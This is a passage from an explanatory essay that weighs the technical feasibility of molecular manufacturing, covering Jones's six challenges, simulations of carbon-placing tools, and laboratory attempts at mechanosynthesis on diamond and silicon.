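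The microscopes are good evidence that a stiff instrument can hold a tip in place to within a fraction of an atom's width. But they are large and have solid frames, and only the last few atoms of the tip have to be small. In a nanofactory, the arm, its joints and its mounting would all be small and would all shake.

### What living cells show

Cells contain many machines a few nanometers across. Drexler's 1981 paper used them as evidence that engineers could build complex molecular machines too. One example is the ribosome, which Drexler and his co-authors later cited against Smalley. Another is ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's main energy-carrying molecule. One part turns like a shaft as charged particles cross a membrane, and the turning drives the reaction.

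These examples show that molecular machines can build things, including other molecular machines. Drexler also argues that engineers should do better than evolution because they can plan and can use diamond, while evolution had no foresight and had to work with soft materials. In Physics World (2004), Jones called the evidence from cells Drexler's most compelling argument, but he rejected the claim that engineers should do better. He argued that billions of years of evolution have adapted cells closely to the physics of very small things in water, and that this physics is unfavorable to rigid machines.

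Jones emphasizes three features of that environment that an engineer would have to counteract in a submarine shrunk to this scale. First, water acts like an extremely thick liquid on such a small object, so the object stops almost as soon as the push on it ends. Second, water molecules constantly strike the object from all sides, which makes it jiggle (Brownian motion) and its parts flex. Third, surfaces that come close together tend to stick.

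Cells make use of random motion and stickiness. In self-assembly, random motion brings molecules together in many different arrangements, and sticky patches hold the ones that fit. At a public debate at the University of Nottingham in August 2005, Jones explained that collisions with the surrounding water make a muscle molecule change shape. This would not work if the molecule were rigid or in a vacuum. He added that ATP synthase converts energy with more than 95 percent efficiency because it exploits these conditions. Cells therefore show that soft machines work in water, but they are much weaker evidence that hard machines would work in a vacuum.

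John Storrs Hall answered Jones at the same event. Hall was then chief scientist of Nanorex, which was developing software to simulate molecular machines. He pointed out that cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers, but bacteria have propellers, and ATP synthase has a motor and a shaft. Evolution produced such machinery only at the nanoscale, so he concluded that the physics there must favor it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rotating parts are absurd at that size, but it does not answer Jones's main point, because the rotating parts in cells are flexible proteins that work in water or membranes.

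Hall's better argument was that people can understand gears and bearings, whereas the inside of a cell is too complicated for them to engineer. A stiff machine may also complete a cycle in about a nanosecond, which is short enough to simulate in full. Many of a protein's movements take thousands or millions of times longer. Rigid machines might therefore be easier to predict, though harder to build.

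Jones's objection applies to machines working in water at room temperature, and he said that an ultrahigh vacuum at 3 kelvins would impose different constraints. Drexler's nanofactory has no water inside, so its parts wouldn't have to move through thick liquid or be bombarded by water molecules. They would still vibrate with heat, and their surfaces would still attract one another. Jones's argument removes much of the support that biology seemed to give to rigid machines, but it doesn't show that they would fail in a vacuum.

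In a later article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Jones wrote that if such devices could work only in the cold and in a vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". That seems too strong. Chip makers already use vacuum chambers to make products that work in ordinary conditions, and a cold, sealed nanofactory could do the same. The restriction would matter far more for self-replicating machines that had to survive outdoors, like those in the AI scenario.

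### Will the parts keep their shape and position?

A few months after the Nottingham debate, Jones posted *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* on his blog. For each challenge, he described the problem and research that could begin at once. He told one reader that he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but would award $2 million for these preliminary studies. He does not claim in any of the six challenges that the technology would break a physical law. A contents page at *IEEE Spectrum* later advertised his article with the words "they violate the laws of physics", but Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* points out that Jones never wrote this. He says in his book that he does not think the approach fundamentally contradicts any physical law.

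The most detailed response comes from Freitas and Merkle, who lead a research effort called the Nanofactory Collaboration and welcomed the criticism. Their *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* turns Jones's questions into a list of tasks, often in nearly his own words. They first posted it in 2006 and last revised it in September 2024.

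Jones's first challenge is whether small diamond-like parts are stable. The gears and bearings in the published designs contain up to about 10,000 atoms, with many strained bonds and a lot of surface. Designers checked them with software that treats a structure as stable if each atom has its usual number of bonds and no bond is badly bent. But atoms at a bare surface have unused bonds, and these atoms often shift and bond with one another, a process surface scientists call reconstruction. Jones cited research showing that some small diamond clusters end up with a coating of graphite-like carbon.

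A machine part can last without having the lowest possible energy. Graphite is slightly more stable than diamond at ordinary pressure, but the energy barrier between the two is so high that diamonds last. A machine part's durability likewise depends on how high its own barriers are. A standard estimate assumes that the atoms make about 10¹³ attempts per second to cross a barrier. At room temperature, a weak spot with a barrier of 1 electronvolt would then last for less than two hours on average, while one with a barrier of 1.5 electronvolts would last for about 50,000 years. If each of the four million atoms in Drexler's arm sat at a spot with the higher barrier, the first rearrangement would still come within about five days.

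Hydrogen provides a partial answer because it can occupy the unused bonds at the surface. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist and critic of Drexler, agreed that diamond and silicon surfaces covered with hydrogen do not reconstruct. Adamantane, the smallest diamondoid hydrocarbon, is fully covered with hydrogen and can melt and recrystallize without turning into graphite. Experiments therefore support the stability of simple shapes. For strained and curved machine parts, Freitas and Merkle propose a research program. They call for quantum-mechanical calculations on the intended parts and ask whether some rearrangements might be regular enough to reverse or ignore.

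The second challenge, thermal noise, has a better answer, at least for a single arm. Jones agreed that *Nanosystems* sets out the right way to calculate noise, and that its calculation for the tip of a positioning arm gives an error smaller than an atom. He objected that the book applied the method to no other engineering design. A machine with many moving parts needs close tolerances throughout. The Nanorex simulations showed the parts wobbling visibly, even though the software held some points perfectly still, and real mountings would wobble too.

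When one spring hangs from another, their variances add, so an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m on a mounting of the same stiffness behaves like a single spring of 5 N/m. In the simple model above, that raises the error rate from less than one in a billion to about one in 80,000. A designer can compensate with thicker supports, but has to do so for every part between the tool and the workpiece.

Rintamaki thinks that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with positional uncertainty. Freitas and Merkle are more cautious and accept that Drexler's calculation, which covers one arm, is necessary but perhaps not sufficient. For whole machines, which are more complex, they propose simulations at room temperature and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, with the mountings free to shake.

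### Friction and motors

Jones's third challenge is friction. Small machines have large surface areas for their volume, and micrometer-scale devices often fail because their parts stick together. Drexler's supporters expect atomically smooth, clean surfaces to prevent this. Jones accepted that clean diamond surfaces slide easily by ordinary standards, especially when their rows of atoms do not line up. But he cited simulations published in 1992 by Judith Harrison and colleagues that showed much more friction than the estimates in *Nanosystems*.

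At this scale, friction means that energy leaks from the intended motion, such as the turning of a shaft, into random vibration. If bonds were perfect springs, the two kinds of motion could remain separate. Real bonds stop behaving like perfect springs when they stretch far enough, and energy then passes from one motion to the other.

Hall replied with simulations. In one, a bearing turned about a billion times per second and needed almost no torque once it was up to speed. In another, a set of planetary gears transmitted more than 90 percent of the power in the right operating range, although its shafts twisted and vibrated. He thought good designs could exceed 99 percent, but said it was also easy to design a device that would overheat in milliseconds.

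These results depend on the force field, the set of formulas that a simulation uses for the forces between atoms. Peter Feibelman, an audience member, said that force fields were typically terrible and meant little without validation. Hall largely agreed, adding that he would not trust his life to his own until experiments had verified it. Independent laboratory experiments have found very low friction in particular materials, but these experiments did not test the diamond-like gears that Hall simulated. David Forrest, the president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, cited measurements on carbon nanotubes that slide inside one another, and Freitas and Merkle cite experiments on graphite layers with mismatched rows of atoms.

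Even a small energy loss matters at the power levels in *Nanosystems*. Rintamaki lists the book's main performance figures, including electric motors that convert more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic meter and a cooling system that removes about 100,000 watts from a cubic centimeter. A cubic centimeter of these motors would handle a billion watts. At 99 percent efficiency, they would release ten million watts of heat, a hundred times what the cooling system could remove. Both figures can be right if the motors fill less than a hundredth of the space or run well below full power, but then the factory as a whole cannot have the motors' power density.

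Heat also makes the first challenge harder. The weak spot that would last 50,000 years at 300 kelvins would last only about nine days at 400.

The fourth challenge is to design the motor. Drexler's version works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse: electrodes put charge on a rotor and remove it, and electric forces turn the rotor in between. Jones called the idea ingenious but found only a broad outline of it in the book. The design needs materials that hold their electrons with different strengths, and Drexler did not settle which ones. Moriarty warned that if they are metals, their atoms may move around at room temperature. The electrons also have to cross a narrow gap without the surfaces touching. The current across this gap is as sensitive to distance as that in an STM, so a thermal displacement of 0.02 nanometers can raise it by more than half.

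When people in the Nottingham audience asked for a circuit, Hall described a simpler motor. Its rotor would carry a fixed charge, and changing voltages on nearby electrodes would pull it around. He suggested carbon nanotubes for the wires and said he and Drexler were still discussing the details. Forrest pointed to an existing motor, in which Alex Zettl and colleagues had used voltages to spin a gold plate mounted on a carbon nanotube. That experiment shows that electrostatic forces can turn a rotor on a nanotube bearing. But Zettl's group made the device by etching, and it is not evidence for the power density Drexler calculated. Freitas and Merkle suggest replacing metal with doped diamond or conducting forms of graphene, and they still list a detailed motor design, with simulations of its main parts, among the work needed.

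### Keeping the inside clean

The reactive tools in a nanofactory would bond to almost any stray molecule, so the interior has to be free of stray molecules. Drexler calls such a controlled interior "eutactic". Jones's fifth challenge is how the factory could take in raw materials and deliver products without letting in water or oxygen. He noted that most problems with ordinary vacuum equipment come from its connections to the outside.

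Drexler's proposed solution is the sorting rotor, a wheel set into the factory wall with pockets on its rim that fit one kind of molecule. Molecules in the liquid outside drift into the pockets, and the wheel carries them through the wall to a conveyor. Supporters cite the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that selective transport works. Jones replied that those pumps depend on flexible proteins and that cells tolerate their mistakes. A cell survives if its calcium pump occasionally moves the wrong ion, but a single oxygen molecule inside the factory could ruin a tool.

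Jones asked for a rigid valve that excludes water and oxygen with 100 percent efficiency, although he later told a reader that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation by osmosis. The factory may not need perfect separation, and *Nanosystems* proposes passing molecules through several rotors in a row. If each rotor let through one contaminant in a thousand, and their errors were independent, five would let through one in 10¹⁵. Making a kilogram of diamond from acetylene, which has two carbon atoms per molecule, would take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. If the supply started out half contaminated, roughly 25 billion contaminants would still get in, or about one for every 2,000 devices if there were fifty trillion devices. A factory with spare devices might cope with such losses, but the thousandfold selectivity is an assumption, and a rigid pocket would have to achieve it against molecules as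 small as water.

An assembler would also have to remove waste. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes one whose raw materials arrive attached to molecular handles. The discarded handles would take up more room than the product, and a pump would have to force them out into the surrounding liquid.

Small chambers have one advantage, which is that they are more likely to be free of stray molecules. According to Freitas and Merkle, a reactive site in a typical laboratory ultrahigh vacuum would last about 1,000 seconds before a stray molecule hit it. But a sealed box of 10,000 cubic micrometers at the same pressure would contain only about a third of a molecule on average, so most such boxes would be empty. The walls might still release molecules, which Freitas and Merkle list as a subject for study.

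Forrest conceded at Nottingham that keeping contamination out was very difficult with existing technology, but he expected it to become possible once people had a system that could build with atomic precision. This may be true of a mature factory, but the first one would need a clean interior before any such system existed. The sorting rotor is therefore a sketch supported by estimates. Freitas and Merkle ask for an atom-by-atom design of a selective pump, and have relaxed the target to "nearly 100%".

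### Finding a path

The last challenge is how to get from present technology to the first working system, and Drexler's supporters disagree about it. The route Drexler outlined to Smalley, which is still only a plan, starts with self-assembled machines in liquid. *Nanosystems* works backward from the finished factory and places the change from wet to dry at the point where these machines build sealed chambers for handling diamond-like materials. Jones objected that wet and dry machines need incompatible surroundings and follow incompatible design principles, and that nobody could judge whether the change was feasible without a concrete proposal for it.

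Freitas and Merkle prefer to start with scanning probe microscopes and place atoms on diamond directly. Moriarty considered this the better choice because many laboratories were already moving atoms with such instruments, and he knew of no one in that field working on Drexler's first stage. He also stressed how little anyone had demonstrated. Ho and Lee had attached carbon monoxide to iron at 13 kelvins, but with an electric current rather than mechanical force. By August 2005 nobody had mechanically pulled a single hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, one of the most basic steps in the proposal, and Forrest could cite only simulations in which it worked.

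Hall said the field had met no "showstopper", meaning knowledge that something could not be done. Feibelman answered that there were "no showstarters" either. The direct route has since produced some experimental results. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article on the move from theory to experiment, describes work with a scanning tunneling microscope (STM) in an inverted arrangement, which began with removing hydrogen mechanically.

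## Evidence from simulation of carbon-placing tools

Nobody could yet place carbon on diamond with a tool, so Freitas, Merkle and several colleagues calculated what would happen if someone tried. They presented their first tool design in 2002. Their analysis of it, published in August 2003, gave critics a specific reaction to examine a few months before the last letters between Drexler and Smalley appeared.

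Earlier calculations had shown that a tool has to closely match its surface. Walch and Merkle's 1998 study, the source of the reaction pictured in *Chemical & Engineering News*, found that a tool could add a carbon atom to one face of a diamond crystal. According to the abstract in the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, the same tool was no use on a face cut at another angle because it bonded at the wrong kind of site.

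### A cage that holds two carbon atoms

The 2003 tool carries a pair of carbon atoms, called a dimer. In the version the team studied most, the tip is triadamantane, a molecule made of three fused adamantane cages. Two silicon or germanium atoms replace carbon atoms in the molecule, and the dimer forms a bridge between them. Carbon usually bonds less strongly to silicon or germanium than to carbon, so the designers expected the dimer to transfer from the tool to a diamond surface.

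The target is a diamond surface stripped of its hydrogen, so that its carbon atoms have unused bonds. A microscope lowers the tip until the dimer bonds to the surface, then pulls the tip away. The dimer could stay on the surface or remain stuck to the tip, which is a specific case of Smalley's sticky fingers problem. Because the atoms involved are known, a computer can calculate which will happen.

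David Mann and colleagues did so in March 2004, in the second paper of a series called *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. Zyvex Labs' patent on the tool, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, includes the same study. The team used density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the energies of atoms and molecules from quantum mechanics. Their model surface had 200 atoms, and the calculations took more than 50,000 hours of processor time.

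### Why the tool took its carbon back

When the loaded germanium tool moves from far away into contact with the bare surface, the energy falls by 3.69 electronvolts, so the dimer bonds readily. Pulling the tool away with the dimer still attached to it takes the same 3.69 electronvolts, while leaving the dimer on the surface takes 4.35. Depositing the dimer therefore takes 0.66 electronvolts more than pulling it back off. For the silicon tool, the difference is 1.85 electronvolts. Mann and colleagues had not expected this, and they concluded that both tools were better at removing dimers than at depositing them.

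The designers' comparison of bond strengths had probably left out part of the energy needed to transfer the dimer. Releasing the dimer leaves the tool with two exposed silicon or germanium atoms, each missing a bond. In the computed structure at contact, some of the new bonds to the surface were also about a quarter longer than an ordinary carbon–carbon bond, which suggests they were weak.

The lowest-energy outcome does not always occur, so the team also simulated the motion of the atoms as the tool withdrew. In five simulated withdrawals per tool, the silicon tool never deposited its dimer and the germanium tool did so once. Mann and colleagues put the germanium tool's success rate at about 20 percent and considered that acceptable for a first demonstration because the failures damaged neither the tool nor the surface.

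One success in five is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 70 percent. The explanation for the success is also weak. Mann and colleagues argued that the extra energy needed to leave the dimer behind was small compared with the 17 electronvolts of internal energy in the system. But that internal energy was spread over about 250 atoms, which gives each less than a tenth of an electronvolt. If the atoms had time to reach thermal equilibrium between the two outcomes at room temperature, an energy difference of 0.66 electronvolts would allow fewer than one success in 100 billion attempts.

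They did not have that time, because each simulation covered one picosecond, a trillionth of a second. A tool working at Drexler's rate of a million operations per second would have up to a million times as long, and a microscope would have far longer. The simulated success may therefore have depended on an unrealistically fast pull.

### How a later simulation changed the result

In February 2006, Jingping Peng and colleagues published *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, which reached a more favorable conclusion. They simulated the tool's movement in steps and found that the germanium version deposited its dimer successfully both at 80 kelvins, roughly the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and at room temperature. The silicon version worked at 80 kelvins, but they could not control the transfer at room temperature. The tin version seemed to deposit its dimer reliably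 but came away distorted. The study took more than 100,000 processor-hours, according to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*.

Both papers used the same software, the same type of approximation and a surface of about the same size, so the change in the result probably came from how the researchers simulated the withdrawal, not from a better treatment of the electrons. The silicon result supports this explanation. If only the energies of the two outcomes mattered, cooling would make the higher-energy one even rarer. But the silicon tool did better at the lower temperature, so the order in which the bonds broke during the pull probably mattered more. That makes the later result believable, but it also means that a different speed or angle of withdrawal could change it.

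Peng and colleagues went on to place a second dimer near the first, and then a third in the gap between two others, which takes more precision. The tolerance for an isolated dimer was 0.05 nanometers across the grooves in the surface and 0.1 nanometers along them. For a dimer going between two others, the tolerance along the groove fell to 0.03 nanometers. That is about as far as heat would move the germanium tool's dimer in any one direction at room temperature, by the 2004 study's estimate. In simulation, adding a crossbar to the tool halved this motion.

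Mistakes also become more varied as a structure grows. The first paper in the series, from 2004, found 19 wrong arrangements for a second dimer placed close to the first. It classed five of them as stable defects because they lay behind energy barriers of more than 0.5 electronvolts. With three dimers on the surface, there were ten stable defects.

Damian Allis and Drexler proposed a rival design in 2005 that avoids the unfavorable energies. Their tool is made entirely of carbon and hydrogen and holds its dimer by strained bonds. When the dimer leaves, the electrons on the empty tool spread out into a stable ring instead of leaving two reactive sites. They calculated that moving a dimer to a typical target would release more than 1.6 electronvolts, and that transfers would fail only about once in 10²⁴ operations at room temperature. This failure rate excludes dimers that land in the wrong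 place and tools that react with stray molecules. Nobody had simulated the tool on a full diamond surface by 2006, but the design shows that the germanium tool's poor energy balance was a fault of that tool and not of mechanosynthesis in general.

### Keeping the tools apart and reloading them

The 2004 study also found that if two loaded germanium tools met, one could pull hydrogen atoms off the other and ruin both. The calculated barrier was 0.48 electronvolts, low enough for two tools held in the right position to react within a small fraction of a second at room temperature. A chemist therefore could not make loaded tools in bulk and store them in a bottle. Something would have to hold each tool in place before and during use.

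A used tool also has to pick up another dimer. The proposed source was acetylene, a gas with two carbon atoms and two hydrogen atoms in each molecule. The barrier to this reaction is so high that, at the study's rates, a single germanium tool in acetylene at about two atmospheres and room temperature would take some 65 million years on average to bind a molecule. At 600 kelvins, the average would fall to about seven minutes. But this assumes the same concentration of gas, so the pressure would rise to almost four atmospheres, and according to the patent, pure acetylene can detonate above 3.2 atmospheres even at room temperature. After the acetylene attached, other tools would still have to remove its two hydrogen atoms.

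### The 2008 toolset

A tool that places dimers is of little use without others to remove hydrogen, put it back and reload the first tool. Freitas and Merkle spent three years working out a complete set, which they published as *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008). The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the set as having nine tooltips and 65 reaction sequences. The sequences cover building diamond and graphene, including carbon nanotubes, and making and recharging all nine tools. Freitas and Merkle used DFT to check the intended reactions and every unwanted reaction they considered plausible.

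This result is the best answer from Drexler's side to Smalley's prediction of "a very, very short list" of usable reactions. The list is still fairly short, but it is closed, meaning that the tools can make and reload one another. A factory would need that property to copy itself. In simulation, at least, a few elements and a few kinds of step are enough to build plain diamond.

The study could check only for the failures its authors thought of. Allis and colleagues later searched for other failures more systematically. In work published in 2011, they used a distributed computing project to deform tool molecules violently in simulation and see what shapes the molecules settled into. This produced 80,000 starting structures and 200,000 calculations. Freitas and colleagues in Russia also examined the path a tool should follow. Foresight Institute's *Modeling the recharging of used hydrogen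 abstraction tool* describes their work as the first extensive analysis of such trajectories, for one of the reactions the toolset needs.

Published designs for gears and bearings include curved and strained parts that would need more than the minimal toolset. The Nanofactory Collaboration still lists an extended toolset for these parts among its unsolved problems. It also asks whether the basic reactions are reliable enough to proceed without checking each one.

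### The Moriarty–Phoenix correspondence

Even a closed set of tools needs a first tool made another way. Freitas had proposed a method in 2004. Tool molecules would attach to a surface with their tips pointing down, and diamond would grow around them from a hot gas, as it does in industrial coating. Each molecule would end up at the point of an inverted diamond pyramid large enough for a microscope to hold.

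Moriarty examined this proposal in a letter to Phoenix, who had asked him to expand on his criticisms of Drexler. Jones published the letter in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* (2004) and agreed with Moriarty that the diamond would probably not grow into the required shape. Phoenix replied that Freitas had a second method, pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and plucking it off the surface. Moriarty answered that Freitas himself called the resulting tool inferior, because nobody could control where the molecule attached, at what angle or how stiffly. Moriarty's reply is strong because all the calculations assume a tool of known structure.

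Jones (2005) published the full 56-page exchange in January, in a second post titled *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, before the more favorable simulations appeared. Moriarty thought that a 20 percent success rate in simulation "does not bode well for an experiment." He set out a seven-step sequence that requires the experimenter to put down one tool, pick up another and return to the same site, and judged it far beyond existing capability. A microscope with two tips would avoid the need to swap tools, but he called it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect even that within five years.

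A machine could tolerate a low success rate if it could recognize each failure and failures did no damage. At a 20 percent success rate, 62 attempts would reduce the chance of never succeeding to about one in a million. The difficulty is recognizing the failures. Phoenix had written elsewhere that backup parts might not be necessary at the level of molecular machines, only for larger units of 100 nanometers or more. Moriarty asked whether he was assuming that the individual reactions were practically free of errors.

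Phoenix and Moriarty also disagreed about how much freedom a designer has in choosing materials. Phoenix had suggested that if the atoms on one of Drexler's surfaces rearrange themselves, the designer should "just choose a different surface." Moriarty replied that very few bare surfaces avoid rearranging. Jones added that the more systems one has to discard, the further one gets from a machine that can build anything chemistry allows. Phoenix's approach is reasonable if a designer needs only one material that works, and Moriarty conceded as much. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he called Drexler's choice of system in *Nanosystems* "careful and clever", but could not see why anyone would extend the claim to practically all elements.

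A reader, Hal Finney, joined in over a reaction in *Nanosystems* that needs two tools at once. One tool bonds to a carbon atom, which loosens the hydrogen attached to it, and the other comes in at right angles and pulls the hydrogen off. Moriarty said that tips with a radius of even one nanometer would get in each other's way. Finney objected that Drexler was describing mature machinery, so the limits of present-day tips could not refute his proposal. Moriarty answered that the forces between surface atoms limit the shape of any tip, including future ones. This is a testable form of Smalley's fat fingers argument, because someone could design two narrow tools atom by atom and calculate whether they hold their shape.

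Moriarty and Freitas ended their correspondence by agreeing to work together in private. Moriarty stressed that he was not endorsing molecular manufacturing, but said he would try one or two steps in the laboratory if someone found a plausible mechanism. He later led such an attempt on diamond.

### What density functional theory leaves uncertain

An exact calculation would have to track how each electron's position depends on all the others, which is impossible in practice for 200 atoms. DFT instead uses the electron density, which is how much of the electron cloud there is at each point in space. The density determines the lowest energy exactly in principle, but nobody knows the formula for one part of that energy, which comes from the way electrons avoid one another. The dimer simulations estimated this part from the density at each point and how steeply it changes there.

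DFT calculations of bond energies and barriers are commonly wrong by a few tenths of an electronvolt. Part of the error cancels when similar bonds are compared, but carbon–germanium and carbon–carbon bonds are not very similar. At room temperature, an error of 0.06 electronvolts changes the odds between two outcomes about tenfold, and an error of 0.2 electronvolts changes them more than 2,000-fold. Cooling makes the favored outcome more certain, but it does not help if the calculation is wrong about which outcome is favored. DFT is therefore good enough for a reaction with a wide margin, such as the 1.6 electronvolts that Allis and Drexler calculated, but unreliable when two bonds are nearly equal in strength.

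It is also less reliable for half-broken bonds, which occur in every withdrawal. Mann and colleagues encountered this problem when they calculated whether two germanium tools would fuse at their dimers. They obtained a barrier of 1.86 electronvolts, which would keep two touching tools from fusing for more than 50 billion years at room temperature, but warned that their method considerably overestimates barriers for this type of reaction. If the true barrier were 1 electronvolt, the tools would fuse in less than two hours.

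More accurate methods and faster computers can reduce these errors, but a simulation still covers only the atoms that the researcher puts into it. The model tool had a known structure, the surface was clean, and there were no stray water molecules. An experimenter has to make the tool and then find out what is on its tip without destroying the tool. The Nanofactory Collaboration thinks the most urgent experimental need is a microscope that can travel a micrometer and return to within 0.02 to 0.05 nanometers of the same spot.

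In a simulation, the researcher also knows where every atom is when the tool withdraws. In a laboratory, someone has to image the surface to learn whether the dimer stayed there, and this proved very difficult on diamond. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) eventually placed carbon on silicon rather than diamond, as described in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*.

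## Laboratory work before 2025 and the attempt on diamond

Experimenters had been moving single atoms for twelve years when Freitas and Merkle presented their first tool design in 2002. Supporters of molecular manufacturing often cited these experiments. In the comments on *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Moriarty objected that they were claiming experiments unrelated to Drexler's proposal. How much such an experiment shows about mechanosynthesis depends on what drove the reaction (force, electric current or heat) and whether a covalent bond formed at a site the experimenter had chosen.

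### From xenon to silicon

In 1990, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled IBM's name with xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They lowered the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope (STM) over each atom until the attraction between tip and atom was strong enough to drag the atom across the surface, then raised the tip to leave it in place. No covalent bond formed. Xenon binds weakly to nickel and slides easily from one resting place to the next, and *Theory of single atom manipulation with a scanning probe tip* (2007) lists it among several atoms and small molecules that were easy to move for this reason.

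An STM can also break strong bonds, but usually with electrons. In 1995, Shen and colleagues used a current from the tip to remove hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon surface. The electrons make a chosen silicon–hydrogen bond vibrate until it breaks, leaving a silicon atom with an unused bond. If the experimenter then lets in a suitable gas, its molecules react only at the bare sites. Researchers have made single-atom transistors this way, as *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The experimenter chooses where covalent bonds can form but does not control how each molecule attaches, because the gas molecules arrive at random and in random orientations.

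Two experiments came closer to building a molecule by positioning its parts. In 1999, Lee and Ho attached carbon monoxide to iron, the result Freitas and Merkle cited against Smalley. A year later, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used electrons from an STM tip to break the carbon–iodine bonds in two molecules of iodobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with an iodine atom attached, on a copper surface. They then dragged the two rings together with the tip and joined them with more electrons. This put a carbon–carbon bond where the experimenters wanted it, but electric current drove both the bond-breaking and the bond-making. The product also lay flat on the metal, so the method did not directly provide a way to build a solid upward. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), these are the only two examples Moriarty gives of using such an instrument to combine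 atoms or molecules into new molecules.

The atomic force microscope (AFM) allowed experimenters to work without the current. In the version relevant here, a sharp tip vibrates just above the surface, and experimenters determine the force between the two from small changes in the tip's frequency. The instrument works at zero voltage, so they can rule out current as the cause of a reaction.

In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pressed an AFM tip gently against a silicon surface at 78 kelvins to pull out a single chosen atom, then pressed again over the gap to fill it with another silicon atom. Force drove both steps, and the second formed covalent bonds at a chosen site, 23 years before anyone did this with carbon on silicon. However, the replacement atom went into a vacancy in a silicon crystal, where it fits naturally. Building something new requires atoms to stay in places where the crystal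 has no such vacancy. The experiment is also hard to repeat. In 2024, Rintamaki set out to recreate an experiment with the same surface, type of microscope and temperature, and called his three-month target extremely ambitious.

Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues went on to combine two elements. In 2005, they made tin atoms in a germanium surface change places with their neighbors. The tip lowered the energy barrier by at least 30 percent, and heat carried the atoms over what remained. For a barrier of 1 electronvolt, a 30 percent reduction makes crossings about 100,000 times more frequent at room temperature. In 2008, the group exchanged silicon for tin between the tip and the surface, drawing patterns one atom at a time. Each new atom took the place of an old one, so the patterns were inlaid in the surface. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026), in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate,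 and Gerber*, call the control impressive but attribute it to a lucky combination of materials that does not transfer easily elsewhere.

### Why a critic took on the experiment

Nobody had yet tested the reactions that Freitas and Merkle were simulating. In the 2004 comments on *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Moriarty had complained that *Nanosystems* gave detailed blueprints for machinery but glossed over the basic chemical steps. Freitas's proposals were specific enough to criticize, and therefore to test.

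Moriarty offered to try a step or two in the laboratory despite his opposition, which he wrote that his correspondence with Phoenix had "firmed up". He also wrote that one successful cycle on a well-chosen material would not "open the flood gates" to molecular manufacturing. But he and Freitas were both interested in the physical problem of how to direct a reaction between single molecules.

The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council awarded Moriarty £1.53 million, then about $3 million, over five years for a project called "Digital Matter? Towards Mechanised Mechanosynthesis", which began in October 2008. According to a press release from the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008), the project would employ one postdoctoral researcher and four doctoral students, with new low-temperature vacuum equipment reserved for the work. Freitas and Merkle were partners, along with specialists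 in diamond and in simulation. Moriarty planned to test reactions from Freitas and Merkle's minimal toolset, which would be the first rigorous laboratory test of specific DFT predictions about mechanosynthesis. Jones, then the council's strategic adviser on nanotechnology, had also been asking for experiments of this kind.

### Ten months on diamond

The team gave up on diamond before testing any of the reactions. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes emails from 2023 in which Moriarty recalled that ten months of work had produced only "a few, poorly resolved" AFM images of the surface. Other researchers had already imaged diamond with an STM, but Moriarty needed an AFM because he wanted to use force to drive the chemistry. Another group published the first AFM images of diamond with atomic resolution in 2010.

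Part of the difficulty with diamond was restoring a blunt tip. On silicon, an experimenter can apply a voltage pulse or push the tip into the surface, which leaves fresh silicon on its end. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back, and may soon have to do it again. Wide, atomically flat surfaces also take much more work to prepare on diamond. On silicon, they are routinely produced by running a current through the crystal to heat it to about 1,200 °C, then letting it cool.

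The team could not have recognized a success without clear images. If a tool had left two carbon atoms on the diamond, the AFM might have registered a sudden change in force as bonds formed and broke, but it could have registered a similar change if the tool had pulled off a hydrogen atom or lost part of its tip. Only sharp images of the same spot before and after could distinguish these outcomes. If the tool worked one time in five, as the 2004 simulation of the germanium design suggested, the team could not have told the successes from the failures without such images.

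The attempt is therefore evidence that development can stall on problems the simulations leave out, but not that the simulated reactions fail. Inexperience may have contributed, since the group had never done force microscopy in ultrahigh vacuum before 2008. But *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, written by a computational physicist, describes the obstacle as nearly impossible for non-specialists to predict.

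The same essay concludes that the calculations about carbon-placing tools were "completely useless" for building a nanofactory until imaging improved. This was too harsh, because the molecule that Cowie and colleagues used to place carbon on silicon in 2026 resembles the 2003 design. Both carry a pair of carbon atoms on an adamantane cage containing germanium, although they hold the pair differently.

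### What the group achieved on silicon

After about a year, the project switched to silicon. On the surface the team used, Si(100), neighboring silicon atoms join in pairs, and each pair tilts by about 19 degrees, with one atom higher than the other. With the AFM at about 5 kelvins and zero voltage, the team brought the tip close to a lower atom until the attraction pulled it up and its partner went down. They could also flip the pair back.

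In this experiment, the force changed abruptly as the pair flipped, and images from before and after showed which atoms had moved. The attempt on diamond lacked this evidence. In hundreds of attempts on the surface's normal pattern, the team never flipped one pair without also flipping a neighbor. Nearby defects made some pairs easier to flip than others, and on the clean surface pulling worked but pushing did not. A designer would have to allow for such effects to treat each site as an independent target.

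Force alone caused the flip, but this was switching rather than construction, because both atoms stayed bonded to the silicon beneath them. The group also tried and failed to move a hydrogen atom from the tip to a bare silicon site.

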